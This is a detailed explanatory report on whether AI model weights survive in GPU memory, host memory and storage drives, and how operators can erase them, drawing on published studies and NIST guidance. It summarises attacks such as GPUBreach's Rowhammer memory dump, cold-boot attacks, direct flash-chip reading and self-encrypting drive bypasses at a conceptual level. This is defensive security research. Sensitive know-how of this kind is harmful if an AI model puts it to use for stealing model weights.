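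Another AMD flaw, made public in May 2026, does affect data-center GPUs. Arawa's *CVE-2026-0427* (2026), a copy of the catalog entry, describes how shared registers that aren't properly cleared could leak data from one virtual machine to another. It lists the Instinct MI210, MI300X and MI325X and the Radeon PRO V710. According to vuln.today's *CVE-2026-0427*, an attacker needs administrator rights inside a virtual machine, which cloud customers often have on the machines they rent. The same page says the registers belong to the GPU's firmware (its built-in control software), so they are unlikely to hold many weights. As of May 15, the entry listed no known exploitation.

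In August 2025, AMD (2025) disclosed a flaw in its graphics products that could expose leftover data from a driver for a trusted execution environment, a component meant to protect secrets. AMD rated the severity as low.

### What a complete memory dump would give

*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) argues that an attacker who copied everything in a GPU's memory could infer where each layer of a model begins, what shape it has and what its values are, even though the copy would be billions of numbers without labels. This is possible because PyTorch, vLLM and similar programs, for speed, put weights in large unbroken regions in a predictable order.

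CloakLM defends against this by shuffling the weights and scattering them across the GPU's physical memory, while the program serving the model still sees them in the right order. Jain and colleagues report almost no loss of speed. They describe their aim as "cost imposition, not secrecy", because an attacker who controls the serving machine's software could find out how the pieces fit together. Their argument draws on attacks against live systems, including one that rebuilt a neural network from the data passing between a CPU and a GPU. The argument should apply equally to leftover memory, where the same bytes would be in the same places.

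GPUBreach comes closest to testing what a dump would give, though it also read live memory. The attack relies on Rowhammer, which means reading some rows of a memory chip so rapidly that bits flip in the rows next to them. Lin and colleagues used these flips to alter the GPU's record of which memory each program may use, so that their program could read all of the GPU's memory. They then copied the memory of a running language model server. The open models they tested had 7 or 8 billion parameters and occupied about 16 GB, and a full copy took about a minute and a half.

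The researchers could identify a model's family in about 15 minutes by comparing simple statistics for each layer, such as the average value and the share of zeros, even when someone had trained the model further. Models from the same family scored at least 0.97 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, though Mistral's models also scored 0.94 against Meta's Llama 2. The experiment supports Trail of Bits' assumption that weights can reveal which open model a victim is using, but it used a full dump rather than 80 MB of fragments.

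Researchers have copied a complete set of weights out of another program's GPU memory, but the models were public and the victim program was still running. Lin and colleagues left it to later research to recover a working model from such a dump. The attack also needed the memory's error correction to be off, and at the time nobody had demonstrated Rowhammer on the type of memory that the largest server GPUs use.

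In the same study, the researchers also tried to steal encryption keys, which stayed in GPU memory for about 0.6 milliseconds before the program freed the memory and NVIDIA's software zeroed it. They had to read each key within that time, and succeeded in 44 of 1,000 attempts. Without the zeroing, they could have read the keys after the memory was freed. A model's weights can stay in memory for months, so an attacker who can read memory while it is in use has much longer to copy them, and zeroing the memory afterward does not prevent this.

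One GPU holds only part of a large model, but a customer who rents a whole server gets all of its GPUs. In the earlier example of a 1 TB model on a server with eight GPUs, each GPU held 125 GB of weights. If the next customer received that server with its memory intact, they could in principle copy all eight parts and reassemble the model. This would require the power to stay on between rentals, the cloud company to skip scrubbing, and the driver to allocate the memory without clearing it.

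## What clears the memory of a GPU server?

Ending a program, resetting the GPU, restarting the server or giving it to another customer clears the GPU's memory only if doing so cuts the power or if some software or firmware overwrites the memory. On older GPUs, these steps often left everything in place.

### When a program gives up its memory

A driver can clear memory when a program releases it or when the next program receives it. Both methods stop the next program from reading the previous one's weights. Clearing on release also erases weights from memory that no program has reused yet. Otherwise, an idle machine could hold an old model in memory for days.

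An administrator may be able to read that idle memory without requesting it from the driver. Maurice, Neumann and colleagues (2014) did this on NVIDIA GPUs in *Confidentiality Issues on a GPU in a Virtualized Environment*. They used the card's control registers to move a 1 MB window across its physical memory, copying the contents at each step until they had all of it. The method failed inside virtual machines, including one rented from Amazon, because the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) supplied imitation registers, so the researchers read only meaningless values.

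Users cannot reliably clear GPU memory themselves. Maurice and colleagues ran a program that requested as much GPU memory as it could get and overwrote it. When they then read the whole card through the 1 MB window, they still found some of the earlier program's data, because the driver had not given the cleaning program all of the memory.

AMD switched to clearing on release for much the same reason. In 2019 one of its engineers, Felix Kuehling, changed the company's Linux driver so that it wipes the memory of computing programs when they release it. He explained that clearing at allocation slowed programs down and was ineffective, because memory could be reused without being cleared. The change probably explains why AMD could list its Instinct data-center GPUs as unaffected by the leak it disclosed in 2025. Clearing on release does not cover local memory and registers, which AMD's GPUs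 clear only in the optional mode described earlier.

NVIDIA's driver normally uses a copy engine, a part of the GPU that moves blocks of data, to clear memory, as Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. This is consistent with Lin and colleagues' finding that a workstation card zeroed freed memory.

Both companies' drivers clear only memory that a program has returned, so the blocks PyTorch keeps for reuse stay uncleared until the program exits.

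### Resets and restarts

A GPU reset restarts the chip without necessarily cutting its power. To find out what data survives a reset, Maurice and colleagues wrote two programs. One left recognizable strings in GPU memory, and the other searched for them after a reset or some other event. They ran the programs on a Quadro card without error correction and a Tesla data-center card with it. Error correction stores extra bits alongside the data so the hardware can detect and repair flipped bits.

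| Event between writing and searching | Error correction off | Error correction on |
|---|---|---|
| Another user takes over | Data found | Data found if the driver stayed loaded |
| Restart without cutting the power | Data found | No data found |
| GPU reset | Data found | No data found |
| One virtual machine replaced by another | Data found | No data found |
| Restart after cutting the power | No data found | No data found |

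The clearing was a side effect of error correction, which works only if its extra bits match the data, so the driver apparently wrote to all of the memory each time it loaded. If an administrator kept the driver loaded between jobs to save time, this clearing didn't happen. Users also had a reason to turn error correction off, since it took up 12.5% of the card's memory.

Other researchers got similar results. *A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs* describes work by Bellekens and colleagues, who found that a reset did not prevent leaks and only a restart with the power cut did. hsmr.cc's *The Palinopsia Bug* reports that old screen contents in video memory were still readable after a restart on all four laptops tested.

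In *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), NVIDIA describes a very different reset, which clears memory deliberately and doesn't depend on a driver reloading. This reset turns confidential mode on or off, and it locks the GPU's memory until the GPU has scrubbed it. The GPU's firmware also clears the registers and on-chip memory before a user receives the GPU.

These accounts can all be true, because the cards tested in 2014 were about a decade older than the H100. But the older results come from researchers who tested for leftover data and found it, while the H100 account comes from the manufacturer. Nertney was also describing a reset that changes the confidential mode, so the same promise may not apply to a GPU that stays in ordinary mode. Repeating the 2014 test on an H100 in both modes would be simple, but nobody appears to have published one.

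A restart can leave data in host memory too. Most servers have error-correcting main memory, which the firmware normally initializes at startup, overwriting what was there. But Linux can start a new kernel directly, without going through the firmware, and administrators use this to shorten restarts. Parts of a model that was in the page cache can then remain in free memory until Linux reuses the space.

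### Between one customer and the next

A cloud company that moves a GPU from one customer to another can reset it, overwrite its memory or cut the power. In the 2014 tests, a new virtual machine could read what a deleted one had left on the same GPU, under both hypervisors tested. Both hypervisors otherwise kept the two machines apart, but neither cleared the GPU's memory.

Maurice and colleagues also rented GPU servers from Amazon, which turned error correction on by default and did not keep the driver loaded. Those settings should have cleared the memory. The researchers worried about customers who turned error correction off, or who used a ready-made system image in which an attacker had turned it off. An attacker could then try to rent the same machine. The researchers did not attempt this because they would have had to rent many servers with no guarantee of getting the right one.

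When the researchers contacted Amazon, its security team replied that it already dealt with such concerns before giving a server to a new customer, but it did not explain how. According to Amazon's EC2 documentation, when a customer stops or terminates a virtual machine, the hypervisor zeroes its memory before allocating it to another virtual machine. That passage does not mention GPU memory, which normally has to be cleared separately. Such statements are evidence that a company intends to clear memory, but without a method or test results they are weak evidence that every GPU was cleared.

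Cost is not a good reason to skip the job. The minimum time to overwrite a GPU's memory is its size divided by its bandwidth, the rate at which the GPU can move data to and from it. NVIDIA gives the 80 GB H100 a peak bandwidth of 3.35 TB per second in its fastest version:

80 GB ÷ 3,350 GB per second ≈ 0.024 seconds

Newer GPUs have more memory but also more bandwidth. NVIDIA lists its Rubin GPU with up to 288 GB of memory and 22 TB per second of bandwidth, so overwriting all of the memory at that rate would take about 0.013 seconds. Real scrubbing is slower because the driver divides the work into pieces and must wait for each to finish. Even at 1% of its peak rate, an H100 would need only about 2.4 seconds, and a server could scrub its eight GPUs at the same time.

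### How the H100 scrubs memory in confidential mode

In confidential mode, the NVIDIA driver runs inside the tenant's protected virtual machine, and its commands to the GPU pass through memory that the host machine can read and change. A malicious host could therefore try to alter a memory-scrubbing command.

Researchers at IBM and Ohio State University worked out how NVIDIA protects these commands, first in a 2025 paper and then in more detail in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. The steps are:

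1. When a program frees memory, the driver divides a large region into smaller chunks and writes commands to zero each one.
2. The driver signs the commands with a secret key that it shares with the GPU, and places them in the memory that the host can read.
3. A security processor inside the GPU, called SEC2, fetches the commands and checks the signatures. It rejects any command that the host has altered.
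4. SEC2 overwrites the chunk with zeros and signals the driver, which can then reuse the space that held that chunk's signature.
5. After the last chunk, SEC2 flushes the GPU's caches (small, fast stores of recently used data) so that the zeros reach the memory itself. It then signals that the whole region is clear.

The signal in the last step is unprotected. SEC2 can check and decrypt data but cannot encrypt it, and the researchers found no key for messages from SEC2 back to the driver. The host could therefore change the signal. The host can also read the commands, which show when the tenant frees memory, but SEC2 would detect any changes to them.

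A forged signal could make the driver treat memory as clear when it still held old weights, but only if the host also delayed or blocked the real commands. The driver runs in the tenant's virtual machine, so the memory would go to another program in that same virtual machine. An attacker would also have to get past the scrubbing at reset to give the old weights to a different tenant. Gu and colleagues reported the weakness to NVIDIA and did not demonstrate a leak.

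NVIDIA has strengthened this part of the driver once. Earlier versions signed scrubbing commands with a key that other commands also used, while newer versions have two keys only for scrubbing. The driver signs the commands with one key and doesn't yet use the other, which the researchers suspect NVIDIA may later use to encrypt the commands.

This account rests only partly on observation. The driver's source code is public, so the researchers could intercept its signing function and trace each request back to the code that freed the memory. SEC2's firmware is closed, so they could not watch it work and inferred what it does from the commands it receives and from NVIDIA's patents. They confirmed that the driver sends signed commands to scrub memory, but they did not read the memory afterward to check that the weights were gone.

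### A fence instead of encryption

The H100's confidential mode leaves weights unencrypted behind a firewall. The protected region can take up about 90% of GPU memory, according to Gu and colleagues.

CPUs that support confidential mode encrypt each protected virtual machine's host memory with its own temporary key. Once the machine shuts down and the key is gone, the leftover data can't be decrypted. GPU memory lacks this protection, so if the scrubbing fails and someone gets past the firewall, they can read the weights.

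NVIDIA left out encryption for the H100's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) because these stacks of memory chips sit beside the processor inside the same sealed package. An attacker would have to open the package to tap the connection between them, which both Nertney and the researchers treat as an attack the design is not meant to stop.

The newer Blackwell generation has one exception, a product whose memory is easier to reach. NVIDIA (2025) states in the release notes for its confidential-computing software that the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition encrypts traffic between the GPU and its memory chips, which are outside the package. NVIDIA does not mention memory encryption in the entry for the B200, a larger Blackwell GPU that uses HBM.

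For the larger GPUs, NVIDIA has focused on the links between them. On Hopper (the H100's generation), several GPUs can serve one protected virtual machine, but they exchange data unencrypted over NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection between GPUs. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the B200 and B300 encrypt NVLink traffic among up to eight GPUs. Models too large for one GPU constantly send intermediate results over these links, so the encryption matters for them, but it does not change what remains in memory when a job ends.

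Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, extends the protection to a whole rack. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72, which combines 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, "encrypts every bus". If that includes the connection between each GPU and its HBM, leftover weights would be encrypted too, but the phrase may equally refer only to links between separate packages. NVIDIA describes security across the full rack but does not say whether it covers the HBM connection, so it is safer to assume that Rubin still depends on scrubbing.

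### After a crash or a fault

When a program crashes, the operating system closes it and the driver takes back its memory, much as it would after a normal exit. A driver that clears memory on release will therefore clear it after a crash too. For GPUs that didn't clear memory, Bellekens and colleagues suggested running a second program alongside the first to erase the first program's data if it ended abruptly.

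If the driver or the whole server crashes, no software is left to start the scrubbing. In confidential mode, the driver and the GPU share temporary keys, which are lost when the driver stops, and they cannot set up new ones until someone resets the GPU. That reset scrubs the memory, so the next user cannot start work on a GPU that still holds the old weights. In ordinary mode, what survives depends on what the driver does when it next loads and on whether anyone resets the GPU first.

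A faulty GPU may stop responding. NVIDIA describes a firmware fault that made Hopper GPUs more likely to drop off the PCIe bus, their connection to the CPU, when operators switched the power off and on. A restart brought them back, and later firmware fixed the fault. The power cut had probably already cleared their memory. A GPU that drops off the bus during a job is a bigger problem, because it can hold its part of the model as long as it has power, and the host can't send it a scrubbing command. The operator then has to cut the power, which a technician would do anyway before removing the board.

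Faulty memory cells can also escape overwriting. Recent NVIDIA data-center GPUs can replace a failing row of cells with a spare one. Ordinary writes then go to the spare row, so scrubbing may not reach the old one. However, a row holds only a few kilobytes of data and loses it without power.

### What happens when the power goes off

Host memory and GPU memory are both DRAM, which stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks, so the hardware has to refresh every cell many times a second. The refresh rate has to suit the cells that leak fastest, and most others can hold their charge for much longer. Once the power is off, the cells gradually drift to a resting state, which reads as 0 in some and 1 in others, and they drift more slowly when cold.

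A cold-boot attack takes advantage of this delay. The attacker cuts the power and quickly restarts the machine with a program that copies the memory, or chills the memory modules and moves them to another computer. Halderman and colleagues (2008), in *Lest We Remember*, tested computers made between 1999 and 2007:

| Condition | Result without power |
|---|---|
| Normal operating temperature | Complete loss after about 2.5 to 35 seconds, depending on the machine |
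| About −50°C, using an upturned can of compressed-air duster | Typically under 1% of bits lost after 10 minutes |
| About −196°C, in liquid nitrogen | 0.17% of bits lost after an hour |

The newer machines tended to lose their data faster.

Halderman's team was looking for encryption keys, which are short and often sit in memory beside other values calculated from them. The team used those values to correct errors in the keys. Weights offer no comparable help. If 1% of bits are wrong, the chance that a 16-bit weight contains at least one error is

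1 − 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 15%

An error in one of the bits that set a number's scale can make a weight enormous, and a few such errors can ruin a model's output. A thief could remove values that were obviously too large, and further training might repair some of the rest. At the liquid-nitrogen error rate, only about 2.7% of weights would be affected. These experiments did not try to recover a large model, so it is not known whether one would still work after such damage.

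Gruhn and Müller (2013) repeated the attack on DDR1 and DDR2 memory but could not make it work on the newer DDR3. One obstacle was that newer memory controllers scramble data before storing it, mainly for electrical reasons. Bauer, Gruhn and Freiling (2016) showed how to undo the scrambling on DDR3, and Yitbarek and colleagues (2017) did the same on DDR4, so scrambling is a poor substitute for encryption. Most current AI servers use DDR5, the generation after DDR4.

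Stealing a whole model in this way would be awkward. A server with 2 TB of host memory might have 32 modules of 64 GB, and its memory controllers spread neighboring data across many of them. The attacker would have to chill all the modules, move them before they warmed up and reassemble the data. Someone who steals a running server could try this, but a repair contractor who receives the machine the next day will find nothing in ordinary memory. NVDIMMs, an uncommon type of memory module, are an exception because they copy their contents to flash storage when the power fails.

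### Memory sealed inside the GPU

An attacker can unclip a host memory module in seconds, but an H100's HBM stacks share a package with the processor and are joined to it by very fine connections. Gu and colleagues judge that opening the package would probably damage the chips permanently. The attacker would also have to keep the package cold enough throughout for the memory to hold its charge.

An attacker could instead leave the package intact, restore the power quickly and read the memory through the GPU itself. NVIDIA designed the lock at reset to prevent this, and Nertney says the lock is meant to stop cold-boot attacks. The attacker would need to defeat it before the GPU finished scrubbing the memory, and scrubbing could take well under a second.

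No cold-boot experiment on HBM appears to have been published, so how long it retains data is unknown outside the companies that make it. GPU memory runs hot, which should shorten retention. The closest evidence is the 2014 test, which found no data on two older GPUs after a restart with the power cut. Those cards had ordinary memory chips at ordinary temperatures, so the result suggests that unplugging a GPU clears its memory in practice. It does not show what a well-equipped laboratory could recover from a chilled GPU.

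### Small chips that keep their data

Some chips on a GPU board keep data without power. A small memory chip stores the confidential-mode setting, so the GPU returns to the same mode after a restart. Flash memory holds the firmware that starts the GPU, and fuses inside the processor permanently store the secret key that identifies it.

These firmware chips usually hold a few megabytes to a few tens of megabytes, which is far too little for a large model. Even with 64 MB free on each board, a 2 TB copy of the weights would need more than 31,000 boards. Running a model normally doesn't write weights to these chips, so if any were found there, someone would have hidden them deliberately. An insider with enough access to do that would have easier ways to take a copy.

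Many AI servers, including those in the Vera Rubin rack, contain data processing units (DPUs), which are network cards with their own processor, operating system and flash storage. A DPU may handle the traffic that brings a model's files to the server, and if its software saved any of that data to flash, cutting the power would not erase it. Anyone clearing a server should therefore treat a DPU's flash storage as another drive.

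## How can weights be removed from a drive?

An operator who wants to remove weights from a drive can delete the file, overwrite it, run the drive's own erase command or, if the file is encrypted, destroy the key. Overwriting works well on magnetic disks but is unreliable on flash memory, the type of chip in solid-state drives (SSDs). On an SSD, the operator therefore has to rely on the drive's firmware or on encryption.

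### Deleting the file

On a magnetic disk, ordinary recovery software can read deleted weights until new data overwrites them. When deleting a file from an SSD, the operating system can also send a command called TRIM, which marks the file's addresses as unused. The drive's controller (the processor that manages its flash chips) may then erase the data at any time.

The addresses can look empty before the controller has erased anything. *In Search of Lost Data* (Schneider, Lautner and colleagues, 2025) describes the commands for eMMC, a kind of flash storage common in phones. After a TRIM command, the addresses read as all zeros or all ones, even if the data is still in the chips. A similar command, Discard, may leave some or all of the original data readable at those addresses.

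A case study at the Flash Memory Summit (2019) examined the storage chip of a Samsung Galaxy phone whose owner had erased it with proprietary software. Analysts found only zeros when they read the chip through its normal interface, but they recovered databases and other data by reading the flash directly.

Software alone can sometimes recover data deleted with ordinary commands. In *Investigation of Data Deletion Vulnerabilities in NAND Flash Memory Based Storage*, Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020) used standard Windows and Linux delete and erase commands on 8 GB and 16 GB flash media, then recovered 100% of the data this way. Small flash media often don't support TRIM, which may explain the result.

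### Overwriting a magnetic disk

A magnetic disk has a fixed place for each address, so new data physically replaces the old. Operators used to overwrite disks repeatedly, sometimes up to 39 times. In the July 2025 draft of its current guidelines, NIST advises against this because the extra passes add very little protection. In 2011, Wei, Grupp and colleagues wrote in *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* that they knew of no public demonstration of bulk data recovery from an overwritten hard drive.

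Overwriting can miss sectors that the disk has retired as faulty, though these usually hold little data. It is also slow, taking about 22 hours for a 20 TB disk at 250 MB per second.

### Why overwriting fails on flash

A flash chip cannot replace data in place. The controller writes data in pages of a few kilobytes, but it can erase only whole blocks, which typically had 64 to 256 pages each in 2011. When a user overwrites an address, the controller writes the new data to an empty page and maps the address to that page. The old data stays in the chip until the controller erases its block.

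The controller also moves data on its own. Each block survives only a limited number of erasures, so the controller spreads erasures evenly across the chips, a practice called wear leveling. Before erasing a block, it copies any pages still in use to another block. When a block becomes unreliable, the controller retires it, possibly with old data still inside.

To have room for all this, SSDs contain more storage than their users can address, which is called overprovisioning. NIST gives the example of a drive with 1,024 GB of physical capacity, of which the user can address 900 GB:

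1,024 GB − 900 GB = 124 GB

124 GB ÷ 2 bytes per parameter = 62 billion parameters at 16 bits

The hidden space could therefore hold a complete medium-sized model, or about 6% of a trillion-parameter model. At 4 bits per parameter, it could hold 248 billion parameters, about a quarter of the larger model. With the same proportion of spare capacity, an 8 TB drive like the one in the earlier rented-server example would have about 1.1 TB of hidden space, enough in principle for the whole 1 TB model in that example.

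These are upper limits. The hidden space contains both empty blocks and data the controller has recently replaced, and anyone reading the chips would have to find the pieces of the model and put them in order. Wei and colleagues wrote 1,000 small files to an SSD and found up to 16 outdated copies of some of them. A file of weights that nobody modifies should leave fewer, but a training run that keeps saving and deleting checkpoints could leave pieces of many versions.

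The example also shows why a second overwrite helps. After one complete pass, NIST's drive contains 900 GB of new data and at most 124 GB of old data. The controller needs empty blocks for the second pass, and blocks that hold only old data are the easiest to reuse, but the controller does not have to erase all of them.

Some drives let their owner adjust the amount of spare capacity. *Forensic Issues and Techniques to Improve Security in SSD with Flex Capacity* (2021) notes that existing technology can hardly guarantee that outdated data on an SSD is deleted, and calls for a new command to verify the deletion.

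### Tests on real drives

Wei and colleagues wrote a recognizable pattern to each drive, applied an erasure method, took the drive apart and read its flash chips directly. Their reader cost $1,000 to build, and they estimated a simpler one would cost as little as $200. They tested degaussing, which uses a strong magnetic field to erase a disk, separately on chips.

| Method | Tested on | Result |
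|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | Files on SSDs and a USB drive | 4% to 91% of the data remained on SSDs, 99% on the USB drive |
| Overwriting a single file | Files on SSDs and a USB drive | Every protocol left data in at least some trials, up to 76% on SSDs and 85% on the USB drive |
| Overwriting free space 100 times | One SSD and one USB drive | 79% to 87% of the deleted data remained on the SSD, 53% to 64% on the USB drive |
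| Overwriting the whole drive in sequence | 8 drives | One or two passes cleared seven; one still had about 1 GB after 20 passes |
| Built-in erase command | 7 drives that the team could check | Four worked reliably |
| Degaussing | 7 flash chips | All data remained |

The results of overwriting a whole drive depended partly on the drive's earlier use. Two passes had cleared one SSD, but when the researchers first filled it in random order, a small piece of data survived a commercial four-pass program. The 1 GB left on another drive could hold about half a billion parameters at 16 bits each, a small fragment of a large model but possibly all of a very small one.

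The results for single files matter most to an operator who wants to remove one model and keep using the drive. Wei and colleagues proposed that controllers "scrub" outdated pages by turning their remaining 1 bits into 0s, without erasing the whole block. In tests, this caused no errors on chips that store one bit per cell but corrupted other data on denser chips. *Page-overwrite data sanitization in 3D NAND flash* (2025) found a similar problem in chips that stack their cells in layers, the type used in most current SSDs. Overwriting a page significantly disturbed erased cells on nearby pages.

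### The drive's own erase commands

The manufacturer's firmware can reach blocks that the user cannot. According to *Is the Data Really Gone?*, a presentation from the storage industry association SNIA, the three main families of drive commands (SCSI, ATA and NVMe) all include a "sanitize" command to erase these blocks. On a magnetic disk, the command can do this by overwriting every physical location.

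An SSD can remove weights with a block erase. Flash stores bits as electric charge trapped in cells, and a block erase applies a high voltage that removes the charge. According to *The easy and fast way to securely remove all data* (Tanguy, 2019), an article by an engineer at the drive maker Micron, this takes about a minute for a 1 TB drive because the controller can erase many blocks at once.

These commands work only if the manufacturer implemented them correctly. Of the 12 drives that Wei and colleagues tested, eight reported supporting the older ATA erase command. The researchers could not check one of the eight because it encrypted its data. Of the other seven, four erased everything. Two had a bug that made them erase only the first address unless someone had recently reset the drive, though they reported the failure. The remaining drive reported success but erased nothing, so a computer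 could still open its file system.

Tanguy accepts that some drives failed Wei and colleagues' 2011 tests but says that none of them were Micron's. Readers cannot check this because Wei and colleagues identified the drives only by letter. Micron later hired the data recovery company KrollOntrack to test the sanitize function on two Micron models, the M600 and the newer 1100, and reported that the function removed all user and system data. This is useful evidence about those two models, but Micron paid for the tests, and its article does not give the method or the number of drives tested.

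Independent tests of newer drives are harder to find. In *Data remanence on solid state storage*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, John suggested that academics repeat the 2011 research on 2025 storage media. Nobody appears to have published such a test on current data-center SSDs.

Some of the 2011 findings should still hold for these drives, which write in pages, erase in blocks and keep spare capacity. Overwriting therefore remains unreliable, and single files remain hard to remove. The failure rate of the erase commands is a poor guide to current drives, because it was measured on seven early SSDs made before the sanitize standard was finished. Built-in commands still require trusting the manufacturer, which NIST still lists as a drawback.

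A newer addition to the NVMe standard lets an operator inspect the result of an erase. Suhler (2024), in *Storage Sanitization*, explains that ordinary reads may fail after a block erase because the drive's error-correction data no longer matches its contents. The addition allows reads despite these errors. The reads still pass through the drive's controller, so this check also depends on the firmware.

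### Cryptographic erase

Cryptographic erase destroys the key to encrypted data but leaves the data in place. Many drives, called self-encrypting drives, encrypt everything they store, and users cannot turn this off.

Such a drive typically has two levels of keys. The media encryption key encrypts the data, and the key encryption key encrypts the media encryption key. The key encryption key may come from a user's password or an outside key server. Destroying the media encryption key makes the data unreadable. Destroying the key encryption key does the same, provided that no other key or unprotected copy gives access to the media encryption key.

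Cryptographic erase is fast because it destroys only the encryption key, which is small. A 256-bit key takes up 32 bytes, and a 2 TB copy of a model is more than 60 billion times as large. NIST says cryptographic erase typically takes a fraction of a second, whatever the size of the drive. The method also covers encrypted data in spare capacity and retired blocks, which overwriting may miss.

Anyone who reads the chips afterward will find the encrypted weights. Trying every possible 256-bit key is infeasible, but a flaw in the encryption method or a predictable key could let someone decrypt the weights.

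### When destroying the key is enough

Cryptographic erase works only if the drive or server encrypted the weights before first storing them. Suppose an operator saves a model to an unencrypted SSD and turns on software encryption a month later. The software replaces each part of the file with an encrypted version, but the controller writes that version to new pages and may leave the originals in the hidden space. Destroying the key would not affect those originals. NIST advises against relying on cryptographic erase in this situation, or when nobody knows whether the drive held sensitive data before encryption began.

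The operator must also destroy every copy of the key. Companies often back up keys, or place them in escrow with someone who can supply them in an emergency, because losing a key means losing the data. Anyone who obtains one of these copies and the old drive can read the weights. Backups of the weights may use a different key or no encryption, so the operator has to remove them separately.

Encryption keys are stored as data on the drive, and a controller that moves data around can leave old copies of them behind. Software encryption is especially prone to this problem because it often keeps keys in the file system. NIST recommends using a second erasure method unless the organization is confident that it has protected the keys and can destroy every copy.

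NIST lists ten points that a buyer should check with a drive's manufacturer, including how the drive generates its keys, which areas it leaves unencrypted and what happens if erasure fails. NIST's sample answer on failed erasure describes a drive that finds a defect where a key is stored. The drive tries to rewrite that location and reports success if the rest of the operation works. The operator would not know that part of the old key might still be there.

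### Flaws in self-encrypting drives

In *Self-encrypting deception* (2019), Meijer and van Gastel examined the firmware of nine SSD models from Crucial, Samsung and SanDisk to find out whether someone with a locked drive could read it without the password.

The researchers rated five drive models as compromised and a sixth as probably compromised. Two others were safe or unsafe depending on their settings, and one was probably safe. On several models, the password had no cryptographic connection to the key. The drive compared the password with a stored value and then unlocked a key it already held. The researchers attached a debugging device to a Crucial MX100 and changed the password check so that the drive accepted any password.

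Forgetting the password of such a drive therefore doesn't destroy its key. A company that discarded the drive without erasing it, believing that the password protected the weights, could give away a readable copy. Windows increased the risk at the time because BitLocker relied by default on the drive's built-in encryption if it had any.

The study also found that setting a password on a Samsung 840 EVO did not always remove the unprotected key. The drive saved an encrypted version of the key, but about one time in 20 it wrote this version to a new place and left the unprotected key in the old one. The researchers recovered such a key and used it to unlock the drive. The drive normally overwrote the old key within about a week of casual office use, but a company that set a password and retired the drive the same day could leave the key there permanently.

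Meijer and van Gastel found no weakness in how the drives generated new keys. Their results mainly concern access to keys that still exist and do not show that a correctly performed cryptographic erase fails.

The study also provides little evidence about data-center drives, because it covered consumer models and only one, the Samsung 950 PRO, used NVMe, the usual connection for server SSDs. It was the model rated probably safe. The CERT Coordination Center's *Self-encrypting hard drives do not adequately protect data* (2018) lists Seagate and Intel as unaffected. Seagate stated that independent laboratories had certified its enterprise drives' protection against these flaws. Such certification is better evidence than a manufacturer's word alone, but it applies only to the models and firmware the laboratories examined.

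### Weights in cloud storage

A customer who keeps weights in cloud storage cannot reach the physical drives. The cloud company may store copies on several drives and move them when one fails. If the customer uploads a replacement file, the service may write it somewhere other than over the original. The customer also cannot run an erase command on the drives, because the drives usually hold other customers' data. NIST says that cryptographic erase may therefore be the only viable option, and advises organizations to find out which erasure methods are possible before they store anything sensitive.

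Suppose the operator with 500 servers in the earlier example had encrypted the model before distributing it and kept the key on a separate key server. Destroying that key could make all 500 copies unreadable, along with any snapshots of them. But every server needs the key to load the model, and software encryption typically keeps the key in host memory while it is in use. The operator would also have to clear the key from all 500 servers and make sure none had saved the key or the decrypted weights to a drive.

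If the cloud company manages the encryption keys, the customer can ask it to destroy one but has to trust that it did. A customer who keeps the key outside the cloud can destroy that copy themselves, but the company's servers will still handle the key or the decrypted weights whenever the model runs there. NIST (2025) says the final version of its guidelines clarifies when keys managed outside the drive may be acceptable for cryptographic erase.

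Drive makers are adding ways to erase one customer's data from a shared drive. Suhler describes a feature called Key Per I/O, which can encrypt each write with a different key. The keys stay in a separate key management system, and the drive does not retain them when it loses power. The drive's operator can then erase one customer's data by deleting that customer's keys, even if the data is mixed with other customers' data. Suhler leaves open how the operator could prove that it had deleted every copy of a key. In 2024, the engineering association IEEE was still writing its recommendations for erasing cloud storage.

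### When a drive stops responding

A failed drive may not accept a command to overwrite data, erase blocks or destroy an encryption key, but its chips may still hold the weights. Wei and colleagues read flash chips without using the drive's controller, so a broken controller is little protection.

Encryption helps if the key is stored outside the drive. If the server encrypted the weights before sending them to the drive, the operator can make them unreadable by destroying the server's key and every backup of it, without relying on the drive. This can also work with a self-encrypting drive whose internal key depends on a key stored elsewhere, but the operator has to be sure that the drive has no unprotected copy of its internal key. Meijer and van Gastel's findings suggest checking this with the manufacturer before the drive fails.

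Without such a key, the operator has to destroy the drive physically. Degaussing does not work on flash, but it can erase a failed magnetic disk if the field is strong enough. Newer disks may need a stronger field than existing machines produce. NIST warns that bending a drive, cutting it or shooting a hole through it may leave parts that a laboratory can read. It also advises against shredding or pulverizing for all but the least sensitive data, because modern drives store so much in a small area. The remaining options include melting and incineration.

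Manufacturers often want a failed drive back before they replace it under warranty. NIST treats a drive exchanged this way as outside the organization's control. If the drive might contain unencrypted weights, keeping it and paying for a new one is safer.

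## What do the rules on retiring hardware require?

The main American guidance on retiring hardware is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, which NIST publishes as SP 800-88. An organization that follows it decides how sensitive its data is, picks a sanitization method to match, checks the result and keeps a record for each item. The guidance has no separate rules for model weights, and private developers are not required to follow it.

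NIST first issued the guidance in 2006 and revised it in 2014. According to NIST, a second revision replaced the 2014 version on September 26, 2025, two months after a public draft. The final text kept most of the draft's structure but expanded the part on cryptographic erase, according to a summary by BitRaser, which sells erasure software. The draft covered destroying the key that encrypts the data or the key that protects it, while the final definition, in NIST's glossary entry *CE*, covers any key that keeps the data confidential. BitRaser adds that the encryption must have a strength of at least 128 bits and that the organization must document each operation in detail.

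### Clear, purge and destroy

NIST's three methods differ mainly in the kind of recovery they should withstand.

| Method | What the operator does | What it should withstand | Medium reusable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Overwrites every address a user can reach, or resets the device to factory settings | Simple recovery through the device's normal interface | Yes |
| Purge | Runs the drive's own sanitize command, destroys the encryption key, or degausses a suitable magnetic disk | State-of-the-art laboratory techniques | Usually, but not after degaussing |
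| Destroy | Disintegrates, melts or burns the medium | State-of-the-art laboratory techniques | No |

The same technique can fall under two methods. Overwriting a magnetic disk with ordinary write commands clears it, while overwriting it with the disk's sanitize command, which also reaches areas hidden from the user, can purge it.

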